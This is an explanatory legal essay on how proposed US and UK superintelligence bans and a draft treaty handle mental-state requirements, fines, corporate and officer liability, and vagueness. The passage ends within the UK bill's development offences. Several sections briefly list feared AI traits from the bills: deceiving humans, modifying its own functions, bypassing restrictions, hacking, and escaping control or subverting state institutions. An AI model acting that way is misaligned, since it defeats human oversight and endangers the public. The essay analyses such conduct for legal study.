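# Criminal Penalties and Corporate Officer Liability in Bans on AI Development

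## What a criminal ban on AI development has to specify

A criminal ban on AI development lets courts punish people or companies for building a forbidden kind of AI system, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. The law has to specify which act it forbids, what mental state the prosecution must prove (what the defendant knew, intended or disregarded), how heavy the penalty is, and who can be charged. Courts more readily insist on proof of a guilty mind when the prison term is longer. That proof is hard to find in a company where one team plans a system, another trains it and a third tests it.

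Two bills from September 2026 specify prison terms. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaigning non-profit ControlAI had drawn up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would allow an individual to be imprisoned for life. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which includes prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

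A treaty can leave most of these choices to the states that sign it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, published it in November 2025. Article IX requires each state to give a domestic agency the power to punish "researchers and organizations" for restricted research, which is roughly research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations of the treaty harder to detect. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, and each state must pass any laws needed to impose them. Article IX does not specify a required mental state or a maximum sentence. The accompanying notes say that penalties may need to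 be severe and cite the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The closest the Article or its notes come to specifying a mental state is a suggestion in the notes that a researcher who "deliberately seeks" to develop superintelligence could be treated as guilty of a crime against humanity.

### The forbidden act and the circle of defendants

Scher and colleagues define the prohibited act far more exactly. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Prosecutors could not safely demonstrate that ability in court, so the draft also sets a limit that an inspector can measure. It bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and requires advance approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps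 because they prevent disputes over qualitative wording, and cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The American bill defines its ban partly by what a system can do. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to deceive humans and to modify its own functions among the traits that would bring a system within the ban. A capability test tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations, but its drawback in a criminal court is that developers may learn what a system can do only after they have built it.

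Under the treaty draft, unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. That presumption works well enough between governments, but an American criminal statute could not safely copy it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not direct a jury to presume the intent that the prosecution has to prove. A drafter concerned about large training runs would do better to make the large run itself a crime.

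Who can be prosecuted also depends on how the law defines the prohibited act. The treaty draft forbids states to assist banned research in any way, and its examples include funding, hosting, teaching and publishing. If a legislature copied that list into a criminal code, an investor, a data-centre landlord and a university lecturer could all face prosecution. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, while millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

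### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers rank mental states by how much blame they carry. Much of the American terminology comes from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, completed in 1962. Congress never adopted it, but federal courts often borrow its definitions. To see how these mental states differ, suppose a town bans lorries of more than ten tonnes from an old bridge, and a driver crosses in one that weighs eleven.

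Under strict liability, the driver is guilty on those facts alone, even if a certified weighbridge had an hour earlier measured the weight at nine tonnes. Negligence also requires a lapse by the driver, such as failing to check the weight when a reasonable driver would have.

Recklessness is the first level of fault that depends on the driver's state of mind. A driver is reckless who noticed the lorry struggling on the hills, realised it was very probably overweight, and drove on anyway. The British bill has its own definition, which depends more on what a reasonable person would have done. A driver acts with knowledge if they have read the loading sheet and know the lorry weighs eleven tonnes, even if they have never heard of the town's rule.

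In most regulatory crimes, acting willfully means acting while knowing that the conduct is unlawful. A driver who knows that the town bars overweight lorries from a bridge, and takes one across anyway, acts willfully. The driver acts purposely if the aim is to put an overweight lorry on the bridge, perhaps to make the bridge collapse.

Calling this a ladder is slightly misleading at the top, because willfulness concerns what the defendant knew about the law, while purpose concerns what the defendant was trying to achieve. A saboteur who had never heard of the weight limit would have the purpose without the willfulness. The meaning of "willful" in American statutes also varies with the offence.

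Courts treat "willful blindness" as knowledge, which matters a good deal for technology companies. A driver who suspects that the load is too heavy and throws away the loading sheet unread does not strictly know the weight, but courts treat the driver as knowing it. Under the standard the Supreme Court stated in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An AI developer that cancelled a capability test because it feared the result would be in much the same position as the driver, but a developer that never thought of running the test would not.

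The level of fault the offence requires also determines what evidence a prosecutor needs. For a strict-liability offence based on computing power, a data centre's usage logs might be enough. A negligence case would need experts to describe how careful developers behave. For recklessness or a higher level of fault, the prosecutor has to show what particular people were aware of or intended, using messages, meeting notes, test reports and warnings those people had read.

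### When the statute is silent

The elements of an offence are the facts that the prosecution must prove, and a legislature can attach a different mental state to each. The bridge rule has at least two elements, driving across and being overweight, and would have another if the town also issued permits. Legislatures often do not specify a mental state. When Congress does not, American federal courts presume that it meant the prosecution to prove one for each element that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal.

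In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the presumption to a federal threat statute that specified no mental state as to whether a message was threatening. Anthony Elonis had posted violent lyrics about his estranged wife and others on Facebook, and the trial judge let the jury convict him if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats. The Court reversed the conviction because that test amounted to negligence. It did not decide whether recklessness would have been enough.

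Four years later, in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Court applied the same reasoning to a fact about the defendant. Hamid Rehaif had come to the United States on a student visa, lost his place at university, stayed in the country, and fired guns at a shooting range. Federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns. The prosecution had proved that Rehaif knew he had the guns, but the Court held that it also had to prove he knew he was in the country unlawfully.

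*Ruan v. United States* (2022) is the closest of these cases to a licensing regime for AI. Juries had convicted two doctors over opioid prescriptions. Federal law forbids distributing such drugs "except as authorized", and a registered doctor has authority to prescribe them for proper medical reasons. The Court held that once a defendant produces evidence of that authority, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew or intended that the prescriptions fell outside it. A ban on large training runs "except under a licence" would have much the same structure. An engineer who sincerely believed the company's lawyers when they said the licence covered a run would have a serious defence, unless Congress had written the statute to exclude that defence.

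Congress can create a strict-liability offence if it does so in clear words, which override the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mental state. The presumption is also weaker for public welfare offences, the regulatory crimes protecting health and safety from which the strict-liability cases on company managers grew. A heavy sentence strengthens it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Court counted a ten-year maximum among its reasons for requiring proof that the owner of an unregistered machine gun knew the gun could fire automatically. If a ban on superintelligence carried 20 years and had no mental-state language, judges would therefore almost certainly read a mental state into it, most likely knowledge.

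What the defendant must have known depends on which act the law forbids. If the crime is building a superintelligent system, the prosecution has to show that the defendant knew the system was or would be superintelligent, and many capable engineers would honestly deny it. If the crime is running more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the defendant need only have known the size of the run, which appears in the project's budget. A compute threshold therefore lets a drafter keep a demanding mental-state requirement and still have an enforceable law, though it will sometimes punish people for runs that were never going to produce anything dangerous.

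### Grades and fines

Under federal law, an offence with a maximum prison term of more than one year is a felony, and one with a maximum of a year or less is a misdemeanor. If the statute creating an offence gives it no letter grade, section 3559 of Title 18 of the United States Code assigns one based on that maximum term. Section 3571 sets general limits on fines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission summarises the limits for individuals, and GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists those for organisations.

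| Grade | Maximum prison term | General fine limit, individual | General fine limit, organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A felony | Life (or death) | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Class B felony | 25 years or more | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Class C felony | 10 to under 25 years | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Class D felony | 5 to under 10 years | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Class E felony | Over 1 to under 5 years | $250,000 | $500,000 |
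| Class A misdemeanor | Over 6 months to 1 year | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Class B or C misdemeanor | Over 5 days to 6 months | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Infraction | 5 days or less, or none | $5,000 | $10,000 |

A misdemeanor that results in death carries the same maximum fine as a felony. An offence with a 20-year maximum would be a Class C felony, the third most serious class. An individual convicted of it could in principle receive probation, which federal law rules out for Classes A and B.

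The limit for each count is the greatest of three amounts: the figure in the table, any figure in the statute that creates the offence, and an alternative based on gain or loss. Congress can also exempt an offence from this rule and set a lower limit. Under the gain-or-loss alternative, quoted in a Department of Justice tax-crime manual (2024), the court may impose up to twice the gross gain that anyone derived from the offence or twice the gross loss that it caused to someone other than the defendant, whichever is greater. The alternative does not apply if working out the sum would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

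If a company is convicted of one felony that earned it $40 million and cost its customers $65 million, the maximum fine is twice the larger amount, or $130 million, instead of the $500,000 in the table. But if the felony was a forbidden training run that inspectors halted before the company had sold anything or hurt anyone, there is no gain or loss to double, and the maximum is $500,000. A prosecutor might argue that the run had attracted investment, but after *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) a jury would have to find the gain proved beyond reasonable doubt. The general rule works well for fraud, where gains and losses can be measured, but badly for a preventive ban. A drafter who wants a fine that a large developer would notice therefore has to write one into the bill, as the British draft does by tying the maximum to worldwide turnover.

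### How a company commits a crime

A company cannot form criminal intent itself, so American law attributes its employees' intent to it. Under the federal rule of corporate criminal liability, a company is guilty when an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved the principle in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), where the railway's traffic managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar refiner. The employee need not be senior, and a company gets little protection from having forbidden the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction even though the hotel's purchasing agent had threatened a supplier against company policy and express instructions.

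Cases are harder when no single employee knew enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), another appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees of a bank knew about a customer's cash withdrawals. Under that approach, an AI company could "know" that a training run was over the limit and unlicensed if its engineers knew the run's size and its lawyers knew it had no licence. But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this approach in 2010, in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC.

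Prosecutors can charge the employee who committed the act, and anyone who knowingly helped, even if the company is also convicted. Prosecuting managers who neither took part nor knew is harder, and depends on the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

A company cannot go to prison, so its punishment is a fine, a period of court supervision, the loss of government contracts or, at the extreme, dissolution. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, calls that last sanction the "corporate death penalty". The accounting firm Arthur Andersen suffered something similar without any such provision. In 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing the investigation into the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the judge imposed a fine of $500,000, the figure in the table. Clients had been leaving since the indictment, and the firm, which had once employed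 some 85,000 people, soon stopped auditing. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to help the firm, because the jury instructions had not required proof that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong.

### Civil penalties beside criminal ones

Like a criminal fine, a civil penalty is money paid to the government for breaking a rule, but it carries no prison term or criminal record. The government usually has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Many civil penalties require no proof of a mental state. Regulators can often move faster than prosecutors, and they can ask a court to order a company to stop, which may be more useful during a training run than any later punishment. Federal agencies also adjust most civil maximums for inflation every year, whereas the criminal limits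 in section 3571 date from the 1980s.

The weakness of a law with only civil penalties is that a rich company can treat them as a cost. The company can often reimburse its executives for fines too, but it cannot serve prison sentences for them.

A law with only criminal penalties also discourages disclosure, because people who fear prosecution keep quiet, and in the United States they have a constitutional right to do so. Scher and colleagues call for both penalties and a secure channel through which researchers can report restricted discoveries they made by accident. Few researchers would use that channel if reporting a discovery meant confessing to a felony.

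Drafters therefore tend to combine the two, with civil penalties for lapses and criminal penalties for serious or deliberate breaches. Under the British draft, for example, a supplier of computing power owes a civil penalty if it fails without reasonable excuse to keep the required register of its customers. Anyone who falsifies that information to conceal it commits a crime carrying up to two years in prison. American law permits both sanctions even for the same conduct. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), bank officers who had already paid civil penalties and accepted a bar from the industry argued that a later prosecution over the same loans would punish them twice. The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead.

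## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The Senate version, S. 5493, would permanently ban superintelligence and any system that shows one of six "precursor characteristics", which its drafters regard as steps towards superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. The ban on precursor characteristics matters most for criminal law because companies may already be running systems that have them.

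### Four forbidden acts

Under the act, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one precursor trait, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. In American statutes, "person" normally includes companies. The ban covers both internal and external deployment, so a company could not avoid it by letting only its own researchers use a model. Developers often use a new model for their own coding and experiments before they sell it, and a model that speeds up AI research would be most useful to them there.

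Possession is probably the widest of the four acts. Some companies publish the weights of their trained models, the numbers that make up a model, for anyone to download. If one of those models had a listed trait, a hobbyist who kept a copy would possess a banned system without having built it. A ban on possession also covers models that companies finished before the ban. The Constitution does not let Congress punish people for building something while it was legal, but Congress can punish them for keeping it after the ban takes effect. The Supreme Court upheld a state law of that kind in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), where a Georgia man had lawfully bought his liquor before the state banned possession of it.

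A venture-capital firm that pays for a training run clearly funds the system. Someone who buys shares from another shareholder probably does not, because the company receives none of the money. It is less clear whether the system is funded by banks that lend to the developer, cloud companies that supply computing in exchange for shares, or customers who pay for a subscription.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

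According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September set a lower threshold for superintelligence than the bill does. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, while the bill covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains. A system that only matched a competent professional at law, medicine and programming could have counted as superintelligent under the summary, but would not under the bill.

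A jury would still have to decide which people the system must outperform. A system might write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a leading commercial lawyer. "Most domains" also requires a list of domains, which a company and a prosecutor would draw up differently. The definition based on destroying humanity doesn't require counting domains, but it has the same drawback in court as the definition in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, because nobody could safely demonstrate the ability.

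### The precursor traits

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason reports that they include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the capacity to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

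Some of these traits are much more relevant to superintelligence than others. A system that can do AI research might help build a better AI researcher, which might then build an even better one. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and many of them worry about it more than any other route to superintelligence. Help with weapons design is dangerous in itself, but a narrow chemistry model that is useless at everything else could provide it.

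Deception is the hardest trait to define. Any chatbot that can play a bluffing game has some capacity to deceive, so the bill would ban most conversational AI if the trait covers every such system. If it covers only systems that mislead their users in pursuit of a goal of their own, prosecutors would need evidence from experiments, and researchers often disagree about what such experiments show.

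### The pause and the federal charter

Stan reports that the bill's pause covers systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, ten times the limit in the draft treaty. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as a sign that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks.

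The pause would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who left posts empty, or a Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders, could prolong it for years.

Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The department's rules would also require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call. A developer that misunderstood its charter could not count on the defence that the opioid doctors had in *Ruan*, because that defence depended on the words "knowingly or intentionally" in the drug law. If Congress wrote "recklessly" instead, a company could be guilty for going ahead despite a serious risk that its charter did not cover the training run.

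### Recklessness and the 20-year maximum

Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Suppose a laboratory's testers tell its research director that the next model has a one-in-four chance of being able to run AI experiments unaided. The director trains it anyway, and it turns out to have that ability. A jury could convict the director under a recklessness standard, but would probably have to acquit if the offence required knowledge, because the director did not know what the model would be able to do.

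To find the director reckless, a jury would first have to find that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. No fixed percentage makes a risk substantial, and a small chance of a very large harm may be enough. The director could argue that the model's likely medical uses justified the risk, though that would be hard to argue about a product that Congress has banned outright. A director who ordered no tests and suspected nothing would at worst have been negligent, which is not enough to convict if the offense requires recklessness.

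The maximum sentence for an individual is 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary gives no minimum sentence and no lesser offence. But Cappelletti (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the maximum applies "in some cases", which implies that some violations carry less. General federal criminal law would cover some less serious offences anyway. For example, lying to the new department would carry up to five years under the ordinary false-statements law.

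Twenty years is a long sentence for recklessness that has hurt nobody, given that the federal maximum for involuntary manslaughter is eight years.

### Attempt and circumvention

Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress has to add attempt to each offence it wants to cover. Sanders and Casar promised penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and the pause. Attempt ordinarily requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, so recklessness would not be enough.

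An attempt to build superintelligence may be easier to prove than the completed offence, because prosecutors would not have to show that a finished system beats humans in most domains. They would have to show that the defendant was trying to build such a system and had gone well beyond talking about it, perhaps by starting a training run. Federal courts generally reject the defence that the plan would have failed.

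AI companies have also been unusually open about their aims. One developer, founded in 2024, is called Safe Superintelligence, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the bill became law, companies would presumably stop stating such aims publicly, and prosecutors would have to look for evidence of them in internal messages.

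The meaning of circumvention is less settled. A developer might train two models with just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations each and merge them, or train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. A court would have to decide whether a company circumvents the pause by deliberately stopping at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Congress faced a similar problem in banking law. Banks must report large cash transactions, and Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the customer knew that splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year. A drafter who wants to punish evasion of a compute threshold should therefore specify what counts as evasion and whether the defendant must know it is illegal.

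### Engineers, investors and policymakers

The ban on developing a system covers engineers on its face, but in practice the recklessness requirement would protect many of them. An engineer who maintains the cooling system, or who cleans data for a model whose abilities nobody has described to them, has not consciously disregarded anything. The requirement would give much less protection to an engineer who ran the tests and then helped with the next stage of training.

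Investors would be more exposed than they are under most criminal laws. Normally an investor is guilty of a company's crime only as an accomplice, which requires intending to help commit the crime and, since *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), knowing about it early enough to walk away. S. 5493 forbids the funding itself. If recklessness is enough for funding too, an investor could be guilty without wanting the company to break the law, for example by reading a pitch that promised an automated AI researcher, thinking it might well be true and sending the money.

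In discussing recklessness, Reason singles out "policymakers" at federally chartered AI companies. American securities rules similarly treat anyone who performs a "policy making function" as an executive officer, whatever their title. By that standard, the policymakers at an AI company would be the people who decide what it trains and releases, such as the chief executive and the head of research, but not an engineer who only carries out their decisions.

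A policymaker's legal risk depends heavily on whether the prosecution must prove that they were personally reckless. If it must, an executive who read the warnings and went ahead could face a long sentence, while one whom nobody told would be innocent. Companies would then have a reason to keep bad test results from their executives. The responsible corporate officer doctrine would weaken that incentive because it bases liability on a manager's authority rather than their awareness.

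### What the "corporate death penalty" means

Sanders and Casar would make companies "subject to the corporate death penalty", but their summary does not set out a procedure. The phrase can mean dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. Dissolution is awkward for the federal government because the states, especially Delaware, create most American companies and ordinarily control their dissolution. The federal government could more easily end a company's right to do a particular kind of business, and revoking the charter in S. 5493 would be an obvious way to do it. A company that lost its charter would still exist, but it could not lawfully build or sell advanced AI.

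Federal banking law already has a similar provision. Since 1992, when a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the bank's regulator has had to begin proceedings that can end in the loss of its charter. The regulator considers how much senior managers knew, whether the bank had policies against laundering, and whether the local community would be left without banking services. An AI regulator with the same discretion might well hesitate to close a company whose models hospitals and government offices used every day.

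No company would have a charter yet during the pause, so revoking charters would not help. To stop the work, the government would need a court order or the power to dissolve the company.

Closing a company also lets others buy its chips and model weights and hire its staff. The summary addresses the most dangerous of these by having the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

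### Would the bill ban today's AI?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason on 19 November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. Schlangen bases this on a press release in which the bill's sponsors say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

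This objection is correct if, as the sponsors claim, current models can automate AI research, because the companies that possess those models would be breaking the law from the day it took effect. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The pause would not cover every system because it depends on computing power. But the ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, covers any system that shows one, and the general-purpose models that medical researchers use are often the same models that write code for AI laboratories.

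Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, rather than for harm they have done. This is a weaker point, because criminal law often punishes conduct that has not yet caused harm. Owning an unregistered machine gun is a crime even if nobody fires it, and a drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence. Such laws make sense when the possible harm is grave and a later prosecution would do little to repair it, which is what the sponsors believe about superintelligence.

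### The vagueness objection

Another complaint is that the bill's wording is too vague, especially "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate". Constitutional due process forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what is illegal, or so loose that officials can enforce them as they please. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because each officer could decide what that meant.

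The objection that the bill covers today's AI is in tension with the objection that it is vague. A law that plainly bans a company's main product may be unwise, but it gives the company fair warning. As Reason points out, people could argue about whether a doubling in speed "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" needs no such argument. A laboratory that had published a report on how its model runs experiments without human help would struggle to persuade a judge that it could not have known the law applied.

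The phrase "could lead to" is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and then guess how risky it was. The Court added that juries can apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A jury in an AI case would assess a real system, which helps the government, but it would also have to predict what that system's abilities might lead to, and experts disagree sharply about that.

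The effect of "could lead to" depends on whether the six listed traits are the only ones that count. If they are, the phrase just explains why Congress chose them, and a jury doesn't have to predict whether a trait could lead to superintelligence. If they are examples of a wider class, a developer could face prison over a trait that the law had not named in advance. Many things could lead to superintelligence, including better memory and cheaper electricity. A court would have good reason to prefer the narrower reading, since judges try to interpret a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional.

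A mental-state requirement can also help a law with uncertain wording survive a challenge in court. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) concerned a rule that lorries carrying explosives or flammable liquids had to avoid crowded roads and tunnels "so far as practicable". A lorry carrying a flammable chemical had exploded in the Holland Tunnel. The Court upheld the rule, partly because the prosecution had to prove that the company knew of a safer practicable route and deliberately took the dangerous one, or had willfully failed to look for a safer one. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), by contrast, the Court struck down a Pennsylvania law on the duties of doctors performing abortions, because its wording about when a fetus "may be viable" was ambiguous and a doctor could be guilty after an honest mistake.

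S. 5493 falls between these cases. Its recklessness standard protects a developer who never saw the risk, which makes the bill safer than the Pennsylvania law. But recklessness gives less protection than a knowledge requirement would, and no mental-state requirement can define a term that the bill leaves undefined. A research director may know that a model saves each engineer two hours a day and still not know whether that counts as "greatly".

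Two Supreme Court decisions offer developers in this position some help. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a civil case about credit reports, the Court held that a company had not recklessly violated an unclear statute when it followed a mistaken but reasonable reading. In a 2023 fraud case against the grocery company SuperValu, it looked instead at what the defendant actually believed. Under either approach, a company that had sincerely and reasonably concluded that its model fell outside the ban would have a decent defence.

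The ban on automating AI research would probably survive a challenge from a leading laboratory, but a prosecution based only on the phrase "could lead to" would probably fail. Congress could remove most of the doubt by making the list of traits exhaustive and requiring the new department to publish a test for each one.

### The sponsors' case

Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let industry leaders make their systems more advanced if they admit they are losing control. He has compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call. Casar considers the industry's voluntary commitments inadequate because each company sets them according to its own tolerance for risk. In a statement from Sanders's office, Casar called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck".

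Some people inside the industry agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, in support of the bill. Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

The argument supports the precursor ban better than the penalties. If superintelligence could escape human control soon after someone built it, the law has to act earlier, and it will inevitably cover some systems that would never have become dangerous. That does not mean everyone who recklessly possesses such a system should risk 20 years in prison. Even some campaigners for AI safety want something narrower. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but "a more measured approach" was needed.

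### Other American drafts

Other drafts have relied on licences, daily fines or, in Tennessee, a felony aimed at a different kind of AI. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act that would require developers of the most powerful systems to get a federal permit. In the U.S. Senate, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. According to Congress Docket, it covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is ten times the threshold for the pause in S. 5493.

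LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that anyone who deployed such a system without complying would owe at least $1 million per day of violation. That is at least $365 million a year, which the largest technology companies could afford but which would ruin a start-up.

As introduced, Tennessee's HB 1455 and its Senate counterpart, SB 1493, would make it a felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide, to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, or to form an emotional relationship with a user. The offence is in Tennessee's highest felony class below first-degree murder and carries a sentence of 15 to 60 years. A developer could therefore face a longer sentence for training a chatbot to provide emotional support than S. 5493 allows for developing superintelligence, although prosecutors would have to prove that the developer acted knowingly.

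| Draft | What it would forbid | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 (2026) | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| Model Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) | Developing the most powerful systems without a federal permit | Civil and criminal liability |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Deploying a system above 10<sup>26</sup> operations without complying with federal testing | At least $1 million a day |
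| Tennessee HB 1455/SB 1493, as introduced | Knowingly training certain companion systems | 15 to 60 years in prison |

### A narrower bill on self-improvement

S. 5493 and S. 2938 both lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. In September, when Republicans controlled both chambers, Cappelletti considered the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass.

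In a later interview, released on 11 November, Casar suggested starting with a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans, Reason reports. The California Democrat Ro Khanna has planned a bill on the same subject. His Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw self-improving AI until the federal government had put safeguards in place, and would create criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

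When Casar was asked how a ban on self-improvement would work, he pointed to S. 5493. But Reason notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. If the skinny bill borrowed the trait about automating AI research, it would still cover the models that laboratories use today. Its drafters could instead forbid a specific activity, such as letting an AI system design its successor and start training it without a named person's approval. A prosecutor could prove that from a laboratory's records, and an engineer would know in advance which step was a crime.

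## The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the United Kingdom

Alex Sobel introduced his bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, about two weeks before S. 5493 reached Congress. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law, though bills of this kind rarely pass without government support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government declined, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

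The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, was due on 13 November. It probably did not take place, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

Parliament often prints the text of a Ten Minute Rule bill only shortly before its second reading, but ControlAI had released a complete draft by the day before Sobel's speech, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write the draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Pinsent Masons' account of Sobel's bill matches the draft in outline: a ban, controls on precursors, new criminal offences and a duty to seek an international agreement. The firm quotes the definition of superintelligence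 with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities", so Sobel's version may contain small revisions.

### A definition based on the security of the state

Under ControlAI's draft, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel also argued for the bill on security grounds, telling the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". In an article for PoliticsHome, he called for the government to treat the threat as a national security priority.

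A British jury, unlike an American one, would not have to compare the system with human beings across most domains. But a hacking program might count as superintelligent even if all it could do was disable police communications.

The draft also restricts three kinds of precursors: resources, skills and accelerants. A resource is a measurable input, such as computing power. A skill is an ability that suggests an AI system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. The system must be able to do these things without meaningful human direction. An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much easier to build, and the only one the draft lists is automated AI research and development.

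These categories have no legal content until a minister makes regulations specifying what each one covers. The draft requires the minister to specify computing power, the four skills and automated AI research, but sets no deadline.

### The two development offences

Clause 7 creates two offences. A person commits the first by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of," superintelligence, and the second by engaging in activities with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing it or helping someone else to do so.

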